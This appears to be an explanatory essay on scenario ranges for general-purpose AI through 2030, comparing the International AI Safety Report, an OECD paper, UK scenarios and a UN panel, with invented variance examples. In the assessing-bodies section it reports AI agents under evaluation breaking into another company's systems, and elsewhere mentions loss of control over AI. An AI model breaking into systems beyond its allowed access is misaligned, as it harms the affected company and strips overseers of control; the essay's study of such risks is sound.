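# Scenario ranges for the future of general-purpose AI, and how much depends on government and society

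## What a scenario range is, and who produces them for AI

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It includes chatbots that answer questions and write software, as well as agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use this definition in the latest edition of the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments started at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. The definition excludes task-specific AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins.

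Since that summit, several groups of experts have tried to describe for governments where general-purpose AI could be by about 2030 and how it could affect people. Each group sets out several possible futures, some very good and some very bad, and many add that governments and societies will influence which one happens. Each of these futures is a scenario, a coherent description of one way things could go, not a prediction. A scenario range is the spread between the most different scenarios that a group considers plausible in its assessment. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the range runs from AI that has hardly improved since 2025 to AI that broadly surpasses human abilities.

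### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A scenario differs from a forecast, which states what will happen or how probable it is. Despite its title, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a forecast that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" than they do now. If they don't, that will count against the forecast, although something likely can still fail to happen.

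A projection is a more guarded claim about what follows if certain assumptions hold. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts under a United Nations mandate, makes one in its preliminary report. The panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that rate continues, the panel writes, AI agents will soon complete tasks that now take programmers days or weeks.

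A small change in the assumed rate of progress can greatly change a projection of AI capability. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon is now H and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months. The Government Office for Science, using measurements by the research organisation METR, puts the horizon of the best models of February 2026 at about 12 hours, at a success rate of around 50%. If that horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach about 1,400 hours by February 2030, or eight months of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 49,000 hours, or some 25 years of full-time work, which is 35 times as long. The trend may not hold, and the measurements cover only software tasks, at partial reliability.

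Hobbs and colleagues describe a scenario on the same subject, "Progress Continues", in which AI systems in 2030 can do many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month. The systems still learn poorly on the job and typically need high-level directions from people. Hobbs and colleagues claim only that the evidence is too thin to rule this scenario out. They do not say that it will happen or that it follows from a trend, and they give it no probability. Such a claim is hard to refute. A single scenario does not fail merely because events turn out differently, though the range as a whole can fail if events fall outside it. One can still object that a scenario's parts do not fit together, or that it is of no use to the people who must plan with it.

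In practice, writers combine scenarios with forecasts. The Government Office for Science does not assess how likely its scenarios are, but its key findings include forecasts that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that a few firms will probably continue to dominate the market for the most advanced systems. Hobbs and colleagues build scenarios and then extrapolate trends to make them more concrete. Bengio and colleagues draw on both the OECD scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters. There is nothing wrong with combining the two, but a disclaimer that "these are not predictions" does not apply to everything in such a report.

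### Possible, plausible, probable, preferred

Futurists classify futures as possible, plausible, probable or preferred, and the Government Office for Science uses the same terms. A possible future is anything that could happen, even by means nobody yet understands. A plausible future could happen given what we now know about how the world works. A probable future is one we have reason to think likely, and it usually continues present trends. A preferred future is one that somebody wants.

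It is possible that every AI developer will lose interest and stop work next year. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow or stop before 2030 for lack of data or energy. They also find current trends consistent with continued improvement, which is the sort of evidence one would cite for calling a future probable. A world in which poor countries gain as much from AI as rich ones is a preferred future for many people. Unlike the other terms, "preferred" expresses a value judgement and can apply to a future of any probability.

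A scenario range consists almost entirely of plausible futures, so its width depends on what counts as "plausible", a word with no precise threshold. Hobbs and colleagues include a future unless there is enough evidence to discount it. This standard is easy to meet, and a lack of evidence against a future is not a reason to expect it. Experts who applied a stricter standard to the same evidence would publish a narrower range.

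The usual reason for not saying which of the plausible futures are probable is deep uncertainty, a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. A casino faces only risk, because it knows the odds at its roulette table, but a ministry planning for AI in 2030 does not know the odds. By 2030 we will know a great deal about that year's AI, and the Government Office for Science has already replaced its first set of scenarios because three years had brought so much new evidence. Its claim that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data therefore seems too strong. But the data may come after the decision, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for firm evidence.

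### What AI can do and how people fare

A scenario range can cover either what AI systems will be able to do (a capability range) or how people and societies will fare (an outcome range). The two are easily confused because it is natural to assume that more capable AI will make the world better, or that it will make the world worse.

An example from medicine, described by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, shows that the effects of AI depend on more than its capabilities. General-purpose AI is good at summarising and structuring information, which reduces the time health workers spend on paperwork. People also ask the same systems about their symptoms, and about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. If the system makes a fluent, confident error in a clinic, a doctor can read the draft and remove it. A worried person at home may believe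 the same error and put off going to hospital. The system is equally capable in both places, but the result depends on whether someone competent checks its output, which somebody has either decided or neglected to decide.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, made a similar point about whole countries when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its report. He said that the benefits of AI appear where institutions, skills and data already exist, and that elsewhere the same technology can displace workers and widen inequality. *Future risks of frontier AI*, an earlier UK government paper, lists geopolitics, access, ownership, safety measures and public attitudes as factors that matter besides capability.

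Much of that list consists of institutional choices, meaning decisions by governments, companies, international bodies and societies that change how AI is built, used or governed. In the autumn of 2026, for example, OpenAI called off the release of its latest model over safety concerns, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The same autumn, the UN Secretary-General asked member states at a summit in Barbados to begin discussing a common framework for managing the risks of AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A hospital that requires a doctor to sign off every AI-written note has also made an institutional choice, on a smaller scale.

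People's choices can affect AI's capabilities as well as its outcomes. Fladgate also report that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. If companies did so, they would shift the capability range.

### Where scenario planning came from

Scenario writing predates general-purpose AI. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, began to write out how a nuclear war might start, spread and end. Because he had no record of past nuclear wars from which to calculate odds, he set down a sequence of events step by step, so that planners had to consider each point where someone would have to make a decision, including those they would rather not think about.

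Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, brought the method into business around 1970. His team described to Shell's managers a world in which the oil-producing countries held back supply and prices rose steeply. This happened in 1973, and the managers had already thought about the possibility. Wack cared more about changing what the managers took for granted than about being right. The episode made the method famous, but one success is only modest evidence that the method works.

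Scenario planning was made for adapting to a future that others would bring about. Shell, for example, could prepare for an oil embargo but could not decide whether there would be one. But the readers of AI scenarios include governments that can regulate AI, fund it, buy it or agree with one another to restrain it. Because these readers may influence which scenario happens, anyone who writes scenarios for them has to decide how to account for the readers' own actions.

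### The assessing bodies

Private organisations also write AI scenarios, as the think tank CFG did in *Advanced AI possible futures*. But the assessments that governments take most seriously come from four bodies that governments set up or belong to.

At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific account of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The UK, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver it, with a secretariat at its own AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates appeared between them, the later being the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025). For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues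 narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This excluded bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, so their absence from that edition is not evidence that those harms have lessened.

The OECD paper is a working paper by six staff members, who used information up to October 2025 and do not speak for the organisation. In the UK, the Government Office for Science advises ministers on scientific evidence. It developed a first set of scenarios with more than 70 experts in 2023 and published it as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in April 2025. It produced the new set of June 2026 jointly with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry.

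The youngest body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed its members, but they serve in a personal capacity, and the UN has no power to review their findings. Their remit excludes military uses of AI, so they don't cover futures that go badly because of AI weapons. Their July 2026 report is preliminary, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027. The panel also issues briefs on pressing matters between reports. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces the first brief, from September 2026, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel distinguished what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control,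 but it did not treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety.

| Assessment | Who commissioned it | Who writes it | May it recommend policy? | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, latest edition by Bengio and colleagues | UK government, on a mandate from 30 nations | Independent experts under Yoshua Bengio | No | Interim May 2024; January 2025; February 2026 | 2030 for capabilities (2026 edition) |
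| OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues | The OECD itself | Six OECD staff | Meant to inform policy; not an official OECD view | February 2026 | 2030 |
| First UK set, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* | UK government | Government Office for Science, with outside experts | Meant for testing policies | Made in 2023, published April 2025 | 2030 |
| New UK set by the Government Office for Science | UK government | The office, the AI Security Institute and the science ministry | Not a statement of policy; meant for testing policies | June 2026 | 2030 |
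| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 experts in a personal capacity | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" | Preliminary July 2026; full report due 2027 | Mainly present evidence; fuller trajectories to come |

The column on policy helps explain the tone of these documents. They may state that government decisions matter and describe what various measures would do, but they mostly don't recommend a particular decision. The line between description and advice is thin. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the full benefits of AI require good governance, and goes on to mention investment in skills and labour-market institutions, which a finance minister could reasonably read as advice.

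The four bodies are also less separate than they look in the table. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The AI Security Institute, which helps to run the Safety Report's secretariat, also worked on the new UK scenarios. In the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs and colleagues thank nine external experts by name, and seven of them are involved in the Safety Report, Bengio as chair and six as senior advisers. The OECD's summary says the paper in turn contributed to the 2026 Safety Report. This overlap isn't improper, since few people can do such work, and Hobbs and colleagues also consulted nine government delegations and a wider network of experts. But where the Safety Report and the OECD paper give much the same range for 2030, they are largely repeating one judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would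 be from two independent groups.

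## The claim that the future is open and depends on choice

These assessments usually say both that general-purpose AI may turn out very well or very badly and that people's decisions will affect which. The second claim may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the first. The wording of both claims has changed since 2024.

### From "determine" to "shape"

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the Safety Report, contains the earliest and boldest version of this claim. It described a wide range of possible paths even in the near future, some with very positive outcomes and some with very negative ones. It added that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and that the decisions of societies and governments "will determine the future of AI".

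A few pages later, Bengio put the claim more cautiously, under the heading "much will depend on how societies and governments act". There he lists what depends on choice: who develops AI and how, which problems they design it to solve, who benefits, whether societies get its full economic value, which risks they run, and how much they spend on research to reduce those risks. The list does not include the rate of technical progress. In the concluding chapter, he names that rate as a separate factor on which further risks depend, alongside technical safety methods, the decisions of governments and societies, and the success of global coordination. If progress is a separate cause, then governments and societies do not determine the future on their own. Progress also results from people's decisions, but if "decisions" covers everything that anybody does, a government cannot learn from the claim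 how much depends on its own actions.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) keeps the interim edition's claim that people will enjoy AI's benefits safely only if someone manages its risks appropriately. Neither edition's sentence identifies who that is. The claim is also close to a truism, since few people would call a benefit safe while its risks went unmanaged. And it gives only a necessary condition, so the benefits could fail to arrive even if the risks were managed very well.

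The UK government listed discussion of AI's uncertain outcomes among the aims of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024, and before the report was published in January, a technical result rather than a new policy had changed Bengio's view of what was plausible. OpenAI had shared early test results for a model called o3, which achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. In a note added to the report, Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He wrote that the same abilities could have profound implications for risks and could also help people guard against malfunctions and misuse.

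In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use a softer verb, concluding that the trajectory of general-purpose AI is "not fixed: it will be shaped by choices". Choices can shape the trajectory without determining it, since other factors may also influence it. The list of who makes those choices has also changed, with developers now first, followed by governments, institutions and communities. A ministry that read the 2024 highlights could think the outcome depended largely on governments and their citizens. Under the 2026 wording, it also depends on companies that the ministry may or may not be able to direct.

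The claim has also become less prominent. In 2024 it appeared in the highlights on the second page of the executive summary. Bengio and colleagues describe how uncertain progress is in their executive summary but leave the claim for the end of the introduction and the conclusion.

A larger change is that the scenarios now describe AI capabilities, whereas the interim edition described good and bad outcomes. In the conclusion of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say it is plausible that by 2030 progress could plateau, slow, remain steady or accelerate dramatically. They present these more specific scenarios and forecasts as a deliberate improvement for policymakers. They are an improvement, because in 2030 we will be able to check whether AI systems have stopped getting better, while we have no test for whether an outcome is "very positive". But the added precision is mostly about what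 AI can do, not how people fare. Bengio and colleagues say separately that the social impact of a given level of capability also depends on where people deploy AI systems, how they use them and how others respond.

The narrower scope of the 2026 edition makes the two ranges harder to compare. A future in which AI cures diseases while lenders and employers rely on biased systems would count as a mixed outcome under the 2024 edition, but the bias would fall outside the scope of the 2026 edition. Differences between the two editions are therefore not good evidence that the range of outcomes has widened or narrowed.

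The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which covers more subjects, calls the potential benefits enormous but warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and our methods of managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. In a passage on acting under uncertainty, the panel describes the benefits as "real but conditional on policy and institutional choices". It says the harms fall on particular populations and grow with blind, misaligned use. Somebody therefore has to act to bring about the good outcomes, but the bad ones can come about through neglect, including a government's delay in deciding.

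The panel's condition is also more informative than the near-truism of 2024 and 2025, because it could be false. A technology could be so easy to use that its gains spread without the investment in skills and institutions that the panel thinks necessary, and whether AI is such a technology is an empirical question.

### A dissent about tone

Bengio and his secretariat tried to reach consensus with the advisory panel, whose members came from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. They showed the members a near-final version of the interim report and offered to print any views that still differed. The resulting page in Bengio's interim report has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. (Since recording a view was optional, the absence of other names does not prove that everyone else was content.)

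Seoighe found the general tone "excessively negative". He granted that the text denies that AI's future is predetermined, but he thought its language could leave readers with the impression that the outlook for humanity is bleak whatever anyone does, which would reduce the report's effect on policymakers. In his other entry, he asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and cover regulatory approaches as well as technical solutions. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments made before developers build or release AI systems, and called their omission significant.

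He did not dispute that the future depends on choice, but he reasonably doubted that a reader would finish the report believing it. His two entries are numbered separately but closely connected. Bengio had restricted the interim report to technical ways of reducing risk, expressly leaving out policy interventions and how regulation might affect the speed of development. Bengio then reported that no known technical method gives strong assurances against harm. A reader who meets a long list of dangers, a list of inadequate technical remedies, and very little about laws or institutions may well conclude that not much can be done. More cheerful prose would not have fixed this, but a chapter on regulation might have helped, even if it had found that many regulations don't work, because the reader would at least have seen the options.

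Seoighe was still on the advisory panel in 2025. In the introduction to that year's edition, Bengio wrote that in most applications, most of the time, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. The corresponding passage in 2024 had no such sentence, and the dissent may or may not have influenced its addition. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues left human rights largely to bodies with a broader remit, such as the UN's. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now counts human rights impact assessments among the promising approaches, and cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as the basis for a practical method.

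### The argument in three premises

None of these documents sets out the reasoning from range to choice as an argument. Written out, it would go something like this:

1. Very good and very bad outcomes are both plausible.
2. Decisions by governments and societies explain part of the difference between them.
3. Those decisions are still open.

Therefore the outcome depends on choice.

The premise about the range has support, but the bad end rests on more analysis than the good end. The worst outcomes Bengio names are large-scale unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and humanity losing control over AI systems, and he says that experts disagree about how likely these are. The best outcomes he names are gains in education, medicine, research and productivity, but he says in both 2024 and 2025 that the Safety Report does not aim to assess AI's benefits comprehensively. The limited analysis is no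 reason to think the good end implausible, but readers who want to know how good "very positive" is will have to look elsewhere.

Even if we accept the range, we can't infer from its width how much the outcome depends on decisions. A couple who have fixed the date of an outdoor wedding face a wide range of possible weather, and they have no influence over which they get. Hiring a tent would change how the guests fare, but not the weather. A narrow range is also compatible with a great deal of influence. The temperature in a house with a good thermostat hardly varies, yet it depends almost entirely on where somebody has set the dial.

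The premise that decisions influence the future needs its own support. The natural way to test it is to compare how people fare when the technology is the same but the decisions differ. Bengio and colleagues frame the claim this way when they write about the social impact of "a given level of AI capabilities". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers some evidence of this kind from countries where similar technology has had different effects on jobs, although those countries differ in many ways besides their policies.

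Bengio's interim report supports the claim less directly. He notes that experts often disagree about risks because they have different expectations about which steps society will take, how effective these will be, and how rapidly AI's capabilities will advance. This shows that many experts believe decisions matter, and their belief deserves some weight. It also means that two experts who agree on every technical point may give very different odds of a catastrophe because only one of them trusts parliaments. An expert's estimate of risk is therefore partly a forecast of politics, and a politician would be wrong to read it as a fact about the technology alone.

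The remaining premise is that the decisions are still open, which raises the question of who can make them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and those companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release conditions internally. The panel also cites a count by the UN's trade and development body, which found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, are not engaged in the major discussions on AI governance. For a small country, the outcome may depend heavily on what everyone decides together and hardly at all on what it decides alone, so the claim that "our future depends on our choices" can be true of humanity but of little use to most of the governments that read it.

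Some decisions also stay open longer than others. The panel observes that governments have passed contradictory rules on AI, but says that "fragmentation is not fate" and that there is still time to agree on shared standards. Other decisions are irreversible. Bengio and colleagues give the example of releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and which the developer cannot recall. The premise that the future depends on choice is therefore true of only some decisions, and the number of decisions for which it is false will grow.

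The premise about range concerns how much there is to win or lose, and the premise about openness is that the outcome is not yet settled. Only the premise about influence connects the outcome to what governments do, and it is the one readers are most likely to think they have already been given.

### An invented example

We can learn little about influence from the range, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that AI progress is either slow or fast, that policy is either strong or weak, and that the four resulting futures are equally likely. We score each future by how well people fare. Slow progress scores +3 with strong policy and +1 with weak policy. Fast progress scores +9 with strong policy and −9 with weak policy.

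The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The mean here is +1, and the four futures lie 2, 0, 8 and 10 points from it. The squared distances are 4, 0, 64 and 100, so the variance is 42.

Statisticians calculate how much of the variance policy "explains" by averaging outcomes over the two speeds. Strong policy averages +6 and weak policy −4. Each is 5 points from the overall mean, so policy explains 5², or 25, of the 42. Slow progress averages +2 and fast progress 0, each 1 point from the mean, so speed explains only 1. The other 16 comes from the interaction between the two, because strong policy improves the slow future by 2 points and the fast future by 18. In this case the claim that much depends on governments is plainly right.

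Suppose fast progress with strong policy scored −7 instead of +9, perhaps because nobody could enforce a well-meant policy. With the other scores unchanged, the mean falls to −3 and the variance to 26. Strong policy averages −2 and weak policy −4, so policy explains 1 of the 26 points of variance. Slow progress averages +2 and fast progress −8, so speed explains the other 25. There is no interaction, since strong policy now adds 2 points at either speed.

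This change also narrowed the range, from 18 points to 12, and removed the very good future. But if both slow futures score +9 and both fast futures score −9, the range is 18 points again, with the same best and worst scores as at the start, and policy makes no difference to the score.

| Invented case | Slow, strong | Slow, weak | Fast, strong | Fast, weak | Total variance | Policy | Speed | Interaction |
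|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy works when progress is fast | +3 | +1 | +9 | −9 | 42 | 25 | 1 | 16 |
| Policy barely works | +3 | +1 | −7 | −9 | 26 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Only speed matters | +9 | +9 | −9 | −9 | 81 | 0 | 81 | 0 |

A wide range of outcomes therefore does not, by itself, show how much choice matters. The top and bottom rows of the table have the same best score, +9, and the same worst score, −9, so the range cannot distinguish them. The top two rows differ only in the result of strong policy when progress is fast, and that difference determines whether policy is the main cause of the spread or a minor one.

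One limitation of the example is that it treats policy and speed as independent, which may understate how much depends on choice. Bengio writes that the pace of AI development depends partly on the regulatory environment. If strong policy makes slow progress more likely, some of the effect attributed to speed in the table belongs to policy. In the bottom row, policy makes no difference as long as nobody can influence the speed, but a government that could choose slow progress over fast would gain 18 points.

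A factor's share of the variance also depends on how much the factor varies among the futures in the set. If the scenario writer assumes strong policy throughout, only the futures in the top row that score +3 and +9 remain. Their variance is 9, and speed explains all of it. Policy seems not to matter in this set because the writer has held it constant, yet dropping the strong policy would still lower the score by 18 points if progress were fast.

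A government can have good reason to act even when policy explains only a small share of the total spread. In the middle row, policy explains 1 part in 26, but people are 2 points better off with strong policy at either speed, so a government should adopt the policy if it is cheap. To choose, a government needs to weigh the difference its decision makes against the cost. The decision's share of the total spread matters much less, though it does bear on how much credit or blame governments deserve for the future.

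The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports one calculation of this type, in a footnote. Researchers asked economists, AI experts, policy professionals and experienced forecasters about growth in US total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The median economist expected about 1.2% a year by 2030, and 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. The vast majority of the variance in the answers lay within the scenarios for AI progress rather than between them, so people who assumed the same speed of AI progress still disagreed widely about productivity. The panel concludes that the dispute is over how labour markets will absorb AI, not over whether AI will advance.

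This leaves room for policy to matter, since governments have some influence over how labour markets work, but it does not show how much policy matters. The disagreement within each scenario also reflects different guesses about how quickly firms will adapt, how easily workers will change jobs, and which economic model is right. Experts could all agree and still be wrong, so the range of their opinions is not the same as the range of possible futures.

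### Denying inevitability

Bengio's claim can be defended against most of this. He wrote that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and he may have meant only that. Many people talk about AI as if no one could change its course. To contradict them, it is enough to show that some decision makes some difference to an outcome people care about, without showing that choice explains a specific share, such as 25 parts in 42. Every row of the table meets this standard except the bottom one, where the speed is beyond anyone's control.

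Read this way, the claim is easy to defend. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defends it in one case, calling persuasion by AI "engineered, not inevitable". It cites research in which training a model further after its initial training made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the wording of its instructions increased its persuasiveness by up to a further 27%. Developers can presumably choose not to use these methods.

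Seoighe's dissent suggests why experts would say something so modest. A policymaker who believes the outcome is settled has no reason to read about managing risks or to fund that work. If the sentence is there to keep that reader from giving up, it needs to be true and noticeable, but it doesn't need to be precise.

The modest reading, that no particular future is inevitable, fits the 2026 wording well, since "not fixed" means only that and "shaped" adds little. It fits the 2024 edition less well, because Bengio also wrote there that decisions "will determine" the future and that "much" depends on them. Those claims are about how much decisions affect the future, and saying that no future is inevitable cannot support them.

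The modest reading also leaves out most of what a government would want from the claim. A minister dividing a budget between AI oversight and hospitals already believes that both do some good. She needs to know how much good each would do, which she can't learn from the claim that the future of AI is not inevitable.

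## How far AI capabilities might go by 2030

How much good a policy does depends partly on what AI systems can do when it takes effect. In their OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues divide the range of possible AI capabilities in 2030 into four scenarios, each named after what happens to the pace of progress.

### Stall, slow, continue, accelerate

In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do some tasks that would take a person hours, but they still make things up, lose track of what they are doing in longer tasks, and need detailed prompting and checking. Companies keep finding uses for them, so AI can keep changing workplaces after it has stopped improving. Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

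In the "Progress Slows" scenario, AI assistants handle well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and they reason about mathematics and science at a researcher's level. But they learn little after release, and most robots still work only in controlled places such as laboratories and warehouses. Antibiotic discovery slowed in a similar way after the 1960s, because researchers had already made the easy discoveries.

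In the "Progress Continues" scenario, AI can do month-long computer tasks, and some robots can do complex work outside factories. AI changes as much in the five years to 2030 as it did in the five years before 2025. Hobbs and colleagues compare this continued progress to Moore's law, under which the power of computer chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades.

In the "Progress Accelerates" scenario, AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks by 2030. They pursue broad goals, revise them when circumstances change and keep learning on the job. Robots still mostly lag behind human workers. The scenario's historical parallel is DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

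These parallels show that a technology can follow any of the four paths, but not which one AI will follow. Aircraft designers ran into a sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound. AI developers may run short of power, data or money, but nobody knows whether any of these shortages will hold them back as much.

Bengio and colleagues use much the same range in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in a section on capabilities by 2030, and say progress could accelerate if, for example, AI speeds up AI research. Their executive summary combines the two lower scenarios into one, in which progress could "slow or plateau", but the difference between them matters to a ministry. After a plateau, officials would be dealing with systems they already know, whereas even slow progress would give them assistants that can do days of work.

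### How the OECD built the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed existing research and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics. They then used standard foresight methods, including horizon scanning (looking for early signs of change) and driver mapping (setting out the forces that advance or hold back a technology). An OECD expert group reviewed the draft scenarios.

The interviewers asked each expert what AI would reliably do by 2030, what it would still fail at, and what evidence pointed either way. The experts expected capability levels that matched the "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues" scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible. Some thought even superintelligence was possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people within decades. Nine interviews are too few to show how common each view is.

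Hobbs and colleagues warn that the four scenarios do not cover every plausible future. For example, progress could be fast until 2027 and then stop, which none of the four names would describe well. A government told in 2028 that progress has stalled would still need to find out how capable AI had become by then.

### Nine scales from 1 to 5

Hobbs and colleagues describe AI capabilities in each scenario using nine indicators that the OECD published in 2025 and that are still in a trial version. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the indicators to compare AI with human abilities. Each runs from 1 to 5, and level 5 means roughly human-level performance. Hobbs and colleagues assigned hypothetical scores for 2030 to illustrate the scenarios.

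| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction (reading and answering social cues) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving (reasoning in several steps) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity (new and valuable work, made on purpose) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking (checking one's own reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
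| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation (handling objects) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence (acting independently in natural surroundings) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The "Slows" and "Continues" scenarios have the same scores for language and social interaction. They differ in whether systems get better at solving unfamiliar problems, noticing their own mistakes, learning and doing physical work. A minister who judges progress by how well a chatbot writes would therefore have trouble telling the two scenarios apart.

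The scale is also coarse. "Stalls" has the same scores as late 2024, although its plateau begins after 2025 and AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Either that year's gains did not raise any indicator by a full level, or the table omits them.

The four main scenarios assume that the different capabilities keep improving at roughly their current relative speeds. Hobbs and colleagues relax this assumption in eight variants, two for each scenario. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of "Continues", developers fail to give their systems good memory. The score for knowledge, learning and memory then stays at level 3, which lowers two other scores. Social interaction falls from 3 to 2, because getting on with people requires remembering them, and problem solving falls from 4 to 3. Such a system could do long tasks and produce creative work, but it would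 tend to fail when a job required it to retain something new.

In "Superintelligence", a variant of "Accelerates", systems exceed level 5, the top of the scale, on the seven mainly cognitive indicators and reach it on the two physical ones. They might do what people do but faster and more accurately, or do intellectual work that people cannot do at all. Hobbs and colleagues think this would probably require algorithms that make much better use of computing power and data. They call the variants of "Accelerates" speculative but consider them plausible, like the other scenarios.

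### The evidence for and against each scenario

For a decade, developers improved AI mainly by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. The computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. More recently, developers have also trained models to reason step by step, rewarding them for correct answers to problems whose solutions a computer can check. Much of the disagreement over the four scenarios is about how long these two methods will keep working.

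One argument that AI progress will stall is that scaling already seems to yield less than developers hoped. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's, yet users in a public ranking did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. Reasoning training may also not carry over from mathematics and coding to other work, and researchers may run out of new ideas, as they did in earlier "winters" of AI research. However, GPT-4.5 scored substantially better on a range of benchmarks, and users who mostly ask for emails may not notice better mathematics. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A complete stall would require all these sources of improvement to fail within a few years, which seems unlikely unless a common cause, such as a collapse in investment,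 stops them all.

Less has to go wrong for AI progress to slow. Scaling may become too expensive, since each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about a hundred times as much computing power as the one before, and the cost of training leading models rose 2.8-fold each year from 2015 to 2024. AI-generated text on the web may also make the data for future models worse. Computing power used for reasoning training has been growing about tenfold a year, but that pace cannot continue once reasoning training uses most of the computing power available, which Hobbs and colleagues expect to happen around 2026.

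Investment is one piece of evidence cited against a slowdown. Analysts projected that the five highest-spending US companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. This shows the companies expect a return, but they could be wrong, and some of the investment only serves existing customers.

Supporters of the "Continues" scenario can point to an estimate that scaling can go on at its current pace until about 2030. By then, a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. The training might draw 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all US data centres at the time of the estimate. Even a model trained at that scale may not learn continually or solve unfamiliar problems, and Hobbs and colleagues list these gaps as the main evidence against the scenario.

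The main evidence for the "Accelerates" scenario is that AI already helps to build AI. By December 2024 it was writing an estimated 29% of the Python code produced by US programmers, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved several algorithms that AI systems use. But trials of coding assistants have had conflicting results. In one set of randomised trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers with an assistant finished 26% more tasks. In another, experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had sped them up. Faster coding would also help less if researchers had to wait for computing power to run their experiments, or if the easy ideas had already been found.

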